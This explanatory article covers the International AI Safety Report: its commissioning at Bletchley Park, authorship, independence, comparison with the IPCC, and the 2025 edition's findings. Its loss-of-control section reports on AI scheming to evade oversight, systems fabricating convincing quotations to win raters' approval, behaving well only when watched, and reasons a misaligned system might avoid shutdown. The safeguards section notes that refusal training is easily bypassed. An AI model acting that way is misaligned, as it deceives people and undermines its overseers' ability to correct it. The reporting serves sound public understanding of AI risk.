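# The International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026

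## What is the International AI Safety Report, and who ordered it?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how to manage those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the process. The Report's writers gather existing research, judge how strong it is and record where experts disagree. They do not run new experiments or recommend policies.

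Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026. An interim version came before them, and two short updates came out between them. Governments take part by nominating members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. A nomination does not bind a government to the findings, and every full edition carries a disclaimer to that effect.

### General-purpose AI and the evidence dilemma

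The Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give summarising text, generating images and writing computer code as examples, and a single chatbot may now do all three. A spam filter falls outside the definition because it does only one job. Bengio and colleagues also include AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt models like it to other work, such as predicting how proteins interact.

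The governments at Bletchley Park used a different term, "frontier AI", for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and for some specialised systems that could cause harm. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. "General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a model can do, so the term can still apply after more advanced models appear.

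The second term, the evidence dilemma, is the Report's name for the problem that AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. According to Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, a government that acts on thin evidence may impose useless or unnecessary measures, but one that waits for better evidence may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm.

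Several AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025. They tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, though they had not shown that the models would do so. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. These were an unnecessary burden if the danger was never real, but a company that waited for proof might not have had it until an attack happened. The 2025 report describes some partial solutions, such as rules that require specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears, or that require developers to supply evidence of safety before release. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

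### What the governments agreed at Bletchley Park

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and both the United States and China attended. On the first day the governments agreed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their agenda included building "a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks and sustaining it as capabilities grew, but they did not mention a report.

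The commission came a day later in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which announced that the countries represented at the summit had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The writers would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more. They would keep to a "narrowly defined scope", the latest work on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The report would appear before the next summit. The UK chose Bengio as Chair and agreed to set up the secretariat, while the other countries would send representatives to the advisory panel.

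The UK ordered the Report and the other governments assented. Later descriptions tend to overstate this assent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the series "mandated by the nations attending" the summit, and *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio) traces the job to a resolution of 30 countries. The commissioning text, however, is a statement by the summit's chair, not a joint statement by the countries. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all countries in attendance welcomed "the UK's initiative" and that digital ministers committed to work together on it. That is real political support, and "mandate" is a fair word for it as long as it isn't taken to mean a legal instrument.

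The participants did not commit to a treaty. Several suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and another suggestion was that governments should in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe. The participants put these ideas off to later summits, starting with those that South Korea and France were to host.

They also did not say how long the Report would last. The statement of 2 November provides for one report, even though its stated aim is an understanding that keeps up with the technology. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (February 2024), a set of principles and procedures, split the report into two instalments, for the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The secretariat was to "explore options" for anything after that.

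The UK government took inspiration for the principles from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. The IPCC is a standing institution with member governments, whereas the Report had no permanent body and was hosted by the UK. When it published the first full edition, the UK government explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until there was agreement on "a suitable long-term international home". At that point, Bengio's extension as Chair covered only 2025.

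### How many countries?

Sources differ on whether 28, 29 or 30 countries were involved, mostly because there are three overlapping but different lists.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The 30 names listed under the next day's statement commissioning the report are the same 28 countries, Mexico and the EU. In 2024 and 2025, the Expert Advisory Panel covered 30 countries, not counting the EU. These were the original 28, Mexico and New Zealand. The UK government's July 2025 notice, *International AI Safety Report*, describes them in its list of panel members as the 30 nations that the UK had invited to the summit.

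"Invited" is more careful wording than the UK government has used elsewhere. It has also written that 30 nations "agreed" at Bletchley to build a shared understanding through the Report, which is true only if the EU counts as a nation. New Zealand is on neither of the summit's lists and joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024.

The totals also include international organisations. The EU and the UN had nominees on the panel from February 2024, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had one by January 2025. The UK counted all three in its figure of 33 "countries and intergovernmental organisations" for the first full edition. The 2026 report has nominees from the same three organisations and from 29 countries, not including the United States. The phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations", common in publicity for the Report, is therefore accurate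 for 2026 only if the figure includes the organisations.

### Names and publications

The Report began as the "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024 the UK government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, in a press release titled *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. This renaming dropped the word "frontier", which was in the full title of November 2023, and no later title has restored it. By May the title had become *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition took the present name, International AI Safety Report, which the February headline had already used, and kept the May title as a subtitle.

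The project's first publication was the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which came out in May 2024, about six months after the commission and in time for the AI Seoul Summit. Seventy-five experts contributed. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, categories that both later editions keep. They disagreed about how fast AI would advance. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or even likely. They also disagreed about large-scale dangers such as AI-enabled biological attacks or a loss of control over AI, and traced much of that disagreement to different expectations about what society would do to prevent them. They found that every technical method for reducing risk had limits, and that methods for explaining why a model gives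 a particular output were "severely limited". The report ends with a section for differing views, and Bengio concedes in his foreword that a first attempt had no doubt missed some evidence and perspectives.

The second instalment, which counts as the first full report, was slightly late. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit in February. Bengio's team then decided that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year and introduced shorter Key Updates on critical developments, as they explained in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The two updates are dated 15 October and 25 November in the Australian government's *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition followed in February 2026, with a release from the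 Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

| Date | Publication | Who nominated the advisory panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Interim report | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 29 January 2025 | 2025 report (first full edition) | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and risk implications | "Over 30 countries and international organisations" |
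| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| 3 February 2026 | 2026 report (second full edition) | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

### The mandate in four parts

The texts from the summit, together with the principles of February 2024, asked for four things that one can later check against events.

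- A shared evidence base. Governments wanted a single account of the research from which all of them could start, and they wanted it kept current. Under the UK government's principles, the writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they do not. They may cite work that has not been through peer review, since the field moves too fast to wait for it, but only if the source is of high quality. An edition that is out of date on arrival would fall short here, and so would one that major AI powers no longer helped to shape.
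- Independence. The Chair has the final say on scope, writers and wording, and the writers stay neutral on policy. Bengio has thanked the UK government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence". This sits a little uneasily with the first part, because the governments whose participation makes the evidence "shared" are also the ones from which the writers have to be independent.
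- A focus on frontier risks. Participants at Bletchley disagreed about priorities, and many wanted equal urgency for harms that AI was already causing, such as bias, false narratives and crime. The commissioning statement nevertheless specified the frontier. The interim report and the 2025 report ranged more widely, into bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 report is narrower and covers what its writers call "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, a choice they support by quoting the Bletchley Declaration.
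- Use by governments at summits. The first report was due before the next summit, and the UK government expected it to inform discussions at future summits and "wider policy making around the world". The Chair can make sure that a report is ready when ministers meet. Whether they use it is up to them, and at Bletchley no government undertook to act on what the scientists found.

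## Who writes the report, and what can governments change in it?

Governments can comment on drafts of the Report but cannot approve or veto the text, because the Chair has the final say. A nominee who still objects at the end can ask for the objection to be published.

### How an edition comes together

The 2026 report took about a year to produce. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), planning ran from February to July 2025, with Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann as advisers to the Chair. Privitera had been the lead writer of the 2025 report and Mindermann its scientific lead. Both stayed on as consultants after July. The team narrowed the scope to emerging risks after what Bengio describes as "extensive consultation".

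Thirty-three people wrote the text. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute. The other 31 were three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most work at universities, think tanks or nonprofit research groups, and none lists a major AI developer as an employer.

Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and the writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 Senior Advisers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations. The Chair appoints the Senior Advisers, who are well-known researchers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The writers and the Chair considered all the reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate". The secretariat, with nine staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, collects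 the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

### What a nominee can do

The rules come from the principles and procedures that the UK government published in February 2024. The panel must meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding, and it gives feedback on drafts. The Chair and the secretariat try to help the members reach consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

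Nominees have no formal power beyond this. They do not vote or choose the writers, though Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the scope of the interim report. The UK government expects them to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which would include any they had argued against.

The UK government's early publicity suggested a larger role for governments. In its announcement of the panel, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". The 2026 report states that the panel "provided technical feedback only", and it does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The 2025 report also states that it "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. In 2026 the wording became "does not necessarily represent". Ministers do write the forewords to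 each edition. In a 2026 foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, a minister in the Indian government, called "fair access to compute and data" essential, a policy position that the Report's writers could not have taken.

One nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, has used the right to publish a dissent, with two entries under "Differing views" in the interim report. In the first, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative" and warned that policymakers might take less notice of a report that made the future look bleak whatever anyone did. In the second, he asked for more on AI's effects on education, information and democracy, and for an account of regulatory options. He also called the lack of a discussion of human rights assessments a "significant omission".

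The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section for objections. The Chair may have settled every objection, or nominees may have preferred not to object in public. Outsiders can't tell which, because the procedures don't require the secretariat to publish the panel's comments.

It is also unclear which rules formally governed the 2026 report. The procedures of February 2024 applied only to the two instalments of the first report and were due for review before any further report. The UK government updated its page on the panel and the procedures in July 2025, but recorded a change only to the list of members. Still, the process that Bengio and colleagues describe for 2026 is close to the old one.

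### The comparison with the climate panel

Bengio has named the IPCC as the Report's inspiration. In both, scientists review existing research and governments nominate experts. They differ in who selects the authors and in what governments do at the end of the process.

The Report's Chair appoints the writers directly, with advice from the secretariat. The IPCC's selection procedure is more elaborate. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), governments and organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of experts picks authors, considering expertise, geography, gender and discipline. The authors work in three groups and try to reach agreement by discussion, without voting. Where they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they may set out alternative interpretations.

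Representatives of the IPCC's 195 member states must approve its summary for policymakers line by line, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. The scientists keep control of the much longer full report.

An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, while Bengio's team produced the interim report in six months. Speed matters in this field. After the 2025 report was written, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had beaten earlier models on several difficult tests, and Bengio added a signed note about the results before publication. That would have been very hard to do in time if 195 governments had needed to agree on the note's wording.

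Line-by-line approval can also make a report less candid. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise, and they see a particular danger when scientists must estimate the likelihood of uncertain future events. Much of the Report is about such events, but its writers can describe a possible loss of control over AI, and say that experts disagree about it, without needing every government to accept the wording. A government also cannot stop publication by declining to take part. The 2026 report came out without a nominee from the United States.

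In return, the IPCC gets commitment from governments, because a government that has argued over a summary and approved every line cannot easily disown it. Pouget and colleagues say this approval helps the findings pass directly into national and international policy, and Bommasani notes that the IPCC's reports have been closely tied to agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol. The officials who negotiate also learn the subject and get to know one another. By contrast, a government can nominate someone to Bengio's panel, receive the finished report and ignore it without contradicting anything it has signed.

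The Report is more like the work of the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) than that of the IPCC. Governments commission UNSCEAR's reports, supply data and review drafts, but they do not approve the result. Pouget and colleagues, who are among the Report's most detailed critics, doubt that a UN body on AI could work this way, because radiation science is fairly stable, while AI is changing fast and is tied to economic and security interests. They wanted the UN to involve governments deeply, as the IPCC does. For the risks of advanced AI, however, they recommended a separate yearly report in which independent academics would have editorial control, as they do in the Report, and policymakers would have only limited input.

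The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes an intermediate design for the UN's panel. Governments on an advisory council could amend a report's wording if two-thirds of the council's members agreed to each change. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible and otherwise by the same majority, so no single government could block a sentence.

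Bommasani, who has helped write every edition of the Report, distinguishes gathering and weighing evidence from bringing scientists to agreement, a distinction that the comparison with the IPCC tends to hide. He considers the Report the best available work of the first kind and thinks it should keep to that job, since the writing already takes many months and over a hundred people. He found no established process for building scientific consensus on AI policy. If he is right, the Report's procedures are not designed for the effort "to drive global scientific consensus" that the British and French ministers described in the 2025 foreword.

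### How independent is it?

When it published the 2025 report, the UK government said, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." On the same page, it thanked industry leaders for "valuable input" and said the Chair and writers had included feedback where needed. Taken literally, these statements conflict. The procedures do support the weaker claim that no company or government could dictate the content.

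The UK government has more ways to influence the Report than any other government. It commissioned the Report, hosts the secretariat and owns the copyright. The chief scientific adviser of the department that published the 2025 report also sits on the Expert Advisory Panel. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study, even describes the first effort as "led and executed by the UK AISI", the institute that hosts the secretariat. The copyright probably matters least, because the government publishes the Report under an open licence that lets anyone reuse it.

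The UK government has a stronger influence on the report through its funding. In August 2024 it announced a £200,000 contract with Mila for the first report, awarded without competition on the grounds that only Mila could supply the services. Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025), a notice on the government's procurement website, explains that the institute needed an outside body to recruit, employ and pay the specialists for the next edition. The resulting contract on Find a Tender, also awarded directly to Mila, is worth £720,000 and runs from June 2025 to March 2026. The two contracts total £920,000, but the full cost is higher because the UK also provides most of the secretariat's staff.

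A funder can apply pressure without editing a draft, for instance by declining to pay for another edition. There is no public evidence that the UK has done so. Pouget and colleagues complain that it "unilaterally established the procedures", but they do not accuse it of changing a finding, and the procedures gave Bengio control of the text. The UK government says that Bengio and the panel agreed the procedures. Both accounts could be true if British officials drafted the procedures and the panel accepted them. The UK published them on the day it announced the panel, which left the members little time to negotiate as a group.

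Companies have had a larger role since the interim report. Bengio excluded them from that report "to avoid conflicts of interest", although Japan's nominee to the panel was a Sony executive. He then invited them to contribute evidence, because they were driving the advances in AI and publishing much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 report, with OpenAI joining the list and Zhipu no longer on it.

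Companies can correct technical errors, and they know unpublished details about their models. They also have an interest in how the writers describe their products and safety frameworks. The writers can reject companies' requests, and in the interim report the writers marked every reference that came from an AI company. But reviewers' comments and the writers' replies are not part of the published Report, so readers have to trust that the writers rejected self-serving requests.

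The civil society review has a similar problem, because at least five of the organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also employed one of its writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the review less external than it looks from the long list of names.

### The Chair and the sceptics

The procedures protect the text from governments by giving Bengio the last word, so his views and interests matter. He is among the best-known scientists warning about AI. In July 2026, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, he spoke of growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said science could not guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm, in a statement carried by Xinhua. He also founded LawZero, a research organisation that aims to build a "scientist AI" to act as a guardrail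 for AI agents, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, which also reports that he is joining the advisory board of the project that the Canadian money supports. He therefore has a professional stake in one approach to AI safety, and a further tie to the British institute whose staff run the Report.

Bengio discloses his LawZero post beside his name in the 2026 report. The range of people he has appointed is a better safeguard. The Senior Advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares many of his fears, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. His co-author, Sayash Kapoor, was a writer on both full editions of the report.

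Kapoor led the 2025 report's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). He argued there that danger should be measured by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it. His example was a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a malicious user might get help with a bioweapon from a language model. Kapoor said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. He has complained that the debate on AI safety drifted from evidence towards speculation about existential risk, but he values the Report for bringing together experts with "wildly different opinions" and for setting out where they disagree.

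This is decent evidence that the Chair has not filled the team only with people who agree with him. It does not show that sceptics and worriers had equal weight, or that everyone who took part endorses the result. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and is the most prominent critic of their warnings, is not named as a contributor to either edition.

### Whose risks?

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that the 2025 report's writers treated safety mainly as a property of models, to be improved by technical means. In his field, system safety, engineers regard safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisations around them. The report's writers acknowledged this approach but left it out of their executive summary. Dobbe also found no explanation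 of how they had decided which risks to include.

The 2026 report looks like a partial answer. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with new sections on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on system safety, was a core writer. The team also gave a rule for choosing which risks to cover, which is to focus on emerging ones. Whether that is a good rule depends on whose problems the Report is meant to cover.

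That question matters most for poorer countries. Pouget and colleagues noted that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part in the first report. They also warned that its narrow focus on advanced AI could frustrate governments more worried about missing out on the technology. They called these limits "inevitable compromises" in a new and urgent project, and praised the writers' varied backgrounds.

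Since then, the 2026 team has added more reviewers, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Indian industry association NASSCOM and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. The panel has nominees from countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. The group of writers has changed less. Nearly all the 2026 writers list institutions in Europe or North America, though Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in Beijing, is a clear exception.

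The Report's scope has narrowed. After the interim report, Bengio promised more on the "AI divide" between countries that benefit from the technology and those that do not, and the 2025 report had a section on the unequal distribution of AI research and development. The 2026 report has no such section, although it does describe how unevenly people around the world have taken up AI. Bengio and colleagues reply that a narrower report complements the UN's panel, which covers the broader concerns. That is a reasonable division of labour, but governments that worry most about being left behind by AI will find less on that subject in the 2026 report than in the 2025 one.

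## What did the first full report conclude in January 2025?

The 2025 report's main conclusion was that the future of general-purpose AI was "remarkably uncertain". Its 96 contributors agreed that AI was already causing harm, for example through scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs, and that no combination of techniques could fully solve these problems. They disagreed about the larger dangers. Some thought AI-enabled attacks, mass job losses or a loss of control over AI were decades away, while others thought AI could harm whole societies within a few years.

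The 96 experts considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024. The UK government rounds their number up to 100. Governments and international organisations nominated only the Expert Advisory Panel, although Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety chaired by Yoshua Bengio* (2025) says they nominated all 96 experts. The UK government added summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on 18 February 2025.

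The report addressed three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques can reduce them. It did not cover the benefits of AI, which it called "vast", so a government cannot learn from it whether a given use of AI is worth the risks.

### What AI could do, and how fast it was improving

AI had improved very quickly on tests. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems ranging from primary school to competition level, the best systems scored about 5% in 2021. In 2024 OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before answering, scored 94.8%. On SWE-bench, a test of finding and fixing software bugs, the top score rose from 2% in October 2023 to 42% about a year later.

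Companies were also investing heavily in AI agents, systems that plan and act on a computer with little human help. In one study of 77 tasks, agents built on the leading models completed nearly 40%, about as many as people who had 30 minutes for each task. The agents did worse on tasks with many steps. The models also made mistakes that people rarely make. When researchers added an obviously irrelevant sentence to primary school maths problems, the accuracy of a preview version of o1 fell by 17.5%.

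The experts disagreed about how quickly AI would advance, even over the following months, and considered slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress all possible. Much of the disagreement was about scaling, which means training models with more computing power and data. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about fourfold each year. If this continued, some models would be trained with about 100 times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The experts thought this was probably feasible, though shortages of data, chips, money or electricity could hinder it.

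It was harder to say whether further scaling would produce the abilities that AI still lacked. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power that goes into a model and how well it predicts the next word in a text. These had held as computing power grew by a factor of a million or more, but they were observed patterns that might not continue. Researchers also could not tell from better prediction which practical skills a model would gain. Some experts expected scaling to make AI reliable on long tasks, and others thought that would take new ideas.

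### Three classes of risk

Bengio and the writers sorted the risks by how the harm comes about.

| Class | How the harm arises | Chapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | AI does harm that its users did not intend | Reliability; bias; loss of control |
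| Systemic risks | Wide use of AI changes society | Labour markets; the global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright |

The report uses "systemic" differently from the EU's AI Act, which applies the word to models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as the computing power used in training. Another chapter, on open models, covers all three classes of risk, since openness can make misuse easier but can also help outsiders find flaws.

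The quality of the evidence varied within each class of risk. Under malicious use, for instance, criminals were already using AI to imitate people's voices for fraud, although reliable statistics were lacking. The evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks still came only from forecasts and laboratory tests.

### Biological and chemical attacks

Much of the new evidence on weapons came from OpenAI's tests of o1. Evaluators rated o1's plans for producing biological weapons above plans by people with relevant PhDs 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the older GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its rating of the model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

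Some of o1's plans contained details that the expert evaluators could not find online, so Kapoor's point about Wikipedia, which came from a 2023 classroom exercise, may no longer have been true by late 2024.

Still, these tests compared written plans, and a good plan is only one part of making a weapon. OpenAI had not measured how much o1 helped novices, and nobody had published a test of novices doing laboratory work under a model's guidance. o1's instructions also left out important safety information, such as when an experiment would produce something explosive. High scores on written questions had previously been a poor guide to how much a model helped people plan. GPT-4 answered 60–75% of one set of weapons-related questions correctly, but plans made with several models of that period were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone.

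The report divided weapons development into stages, from planning and getting materials, through design, building and testing, to mass production and release. Chatbots were most useful for planning. Specialised tools could help with design, but also had obvious medical uses. One, EVEscape, predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Such predictions could help scientists prepare vaccines in advance, or help an attacker design a virus that evades immunity. The last stages remained very difficult, and problems with production and dispersal had caused some state weapons programmes to fail.

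One study found that software used to screen DNA orders missed many dangerous sequences designed with AI, but that updates could raise detection to about 97%. The design tools themselves are harder to safeguard, because the outputs that help make medicines overlap with those that help make weapons.

The experts found this risk particularly hard to assess because much of the research is classified and the most informative experiments would be dangerous or illegal. They could say that AI was lowering some barriers to making weapons, but not by how much.

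### Loss of control

The report defined "loss of control" as a future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This could happen passively, if people handed over more and more decisions and stopped checking them. Most research, and most of the chapter, is about active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight.

The experts agreed that the AI of the time could not do this. Future systems could do it only if they had the right capabilities and used them against their overseers. Researchers had proposed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, hacking and self-replication, but did not know which combinations would be enough. There were early signs of some of these capabilities. An outside organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI reported that the model had the basic capabilities for simple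 "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight.

An AI system might use such capabilities because somebody tells it to. The report puts this case under malfunctions, where it fits awkwardly, and notes that hardly anyone had studied how to prevent it. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of developers and users, and the chapter describes two ways training can produce it.

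The first is feedback that rewards the wrong thing. In one study, people under time pressure rated summaries written by an AI system. The system learned to write more convincing summaries instead of more accurate ones, and some contained invented quotations that the raters believed.

The second is learning the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers rewarded a system for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old place. More worryingly, an AI system that could tell when people were watching might learn to behave well only then, which the report compares to a dog that stays off the sofa only when its owner is home. There was little evidence on how likely this was in practice.

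Some researchers have also made a mathematical case for concern. An overseer who can switch a system off can stop it from achieving almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal will usually have a reason to avoid oversight. In some mathematical models, most of the ways a capable system could generalise from its training lead it to avoid oversight. However, some of the key models wrongly assume that every way of generalising is equally likely. They also depend on the idea of an AI system's "goals", which researchers cannot directly observe.

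Some experts thought losing control of AI within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. Part of this disagreement came from the earlier one about the speed of progress. The report judged that the necessary capabilities were unlikely to appear within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case it could not rule them out. Experts also disagreed about how bad the result would be. Some took human extinction seriously, but nobody had described in much detail how it would happen, and the report noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

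### Labour markets

The International AI Safety Report used data from real workplaces to assess AI's effect on jobs. One study estimated that the AI of the time could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These effects include making workers more productive. With AI, customer service agents became 14% more productive on average, and programmers finished one test task 55.8% faster.

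There were early signs of losses too. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs advertised on one online marketplace by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. But among US firms that used AI, 27% said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks and only 5% said it had changed how many people they employed. More than half of those changes were increases.

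People were taking up generative AI faster than they had taken up personal computers or the internet, and about a quarter of US workers used it every week. Businesses were adopting AI more slowly, and their use varied by industry. About 18% of US firms in the information sector used AI of some kind, compared with 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Cost was one obstacle, as one study found that only 23% of the visual tasks that computers could take over were worth automating at the prices of the time.

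AI's likely effect on inequality was unclear. In the US, language models were most relevant to jobs paying around $90,000 a year, so well-paid workers might gain most, or have most to lose. Within many occupations, however, the least experienced workers improved most when they used AI. AI could therefore widen pay gaps between occupations while narrowing them within an occupation.

Economists disagreed about whether widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years. They had different expectations about how fast AI would improve, how much work it could do and how quickly firms would adopt it. Even if new jobs eventually replaced the old ones, some people would be badly hurt in the meantime. Studies of earlier layoffs found that workers could earn 5–30% less for as long as 20 years, even after finding new jobs. The International AI Safety Report found little evidence that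 retraining, the usual remedy, works.

### How well could anyone manage the risks?

The International AI Safety Report found several useful techniques for managing risks, but none that offered the guarantees or numerical risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields. Some regulators require nuclear reactor operators to estimate the chance of certain accidents and keep it below a set limit. AI developers had no reliable way to make such an estimate.

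Developers mostly relied on spot checks, testing a model in a limited set of situations. These checks could find problems but could not show that a model was safe. Outside evaluators sometimes had only a few days with a new model before its release. Developers also trained models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers could usually get around this training with moderate effort. Users found ways past o1's safeguards within days. In an experiment with the older GPT-3.5, further training on just ten harmful examples undid its safeguards.

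Other methods had similar limits. Attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often only hid it. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs could mislead. Warning labels helped people spot deepfakes, but in one study they raised the detection rate only from 10.7% to 21.6%. According to the report, the most promising approach was to use several imperfect safeguards together, so that one might catch what another missed, but this would do much less for systemic risks such as job losses.

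The International AI Safety Report also described pressures that have little to do with technology. A company that spends time on safety may fall behind its competitors, and governments know much less about the models than the companies do.

Most chapters end with a list of missing evidence. Among the gaps were:

- any complete and current index of what AI can do, or a standard way to measure how much it helps people with a task
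- tests of AI in realistic cyberattacks, including attacks where people and AI work together
- research on passive loss of control
- data on AI use and its effects on jobs outside the US
- evidence that training programmes or new computing infrastructure would help poorer countries develop their own AI
- proof that safety measures work outside the laboratory.

### The Chair's note on o3

Bengio's late note on OpenAI's o3, which had not yet been released, includes a chart comparing the model with earlier ones on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), ARC-AGI (abstract reasoning), AIME (a mathematics competition for school students) and SWE-bench. He wrote that o3 did better than many human experts on some of the field's hardest tests. On abstract reasoning, it performed at a level that he and many others had until recently thought was out of reach.

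The note most directly affected the report's judgement about how fast AI would advance. Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. The results suggested that developers could overcome some weaknesses by giving a model more computing power while it worked on a problem, even if larger training runs brought smaller gains. This makes a model more expensive to run, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down.

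The text still said that progress might be slow. Bengio left all of its risk assessments unchanged but asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts made them. Footnotes to the passages on the pace of progress, the evidence dilemma, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons refer readers to his note. The chapters on loss of control and jobs do not open with such a footnote, although he said the results mattered for both subjects.

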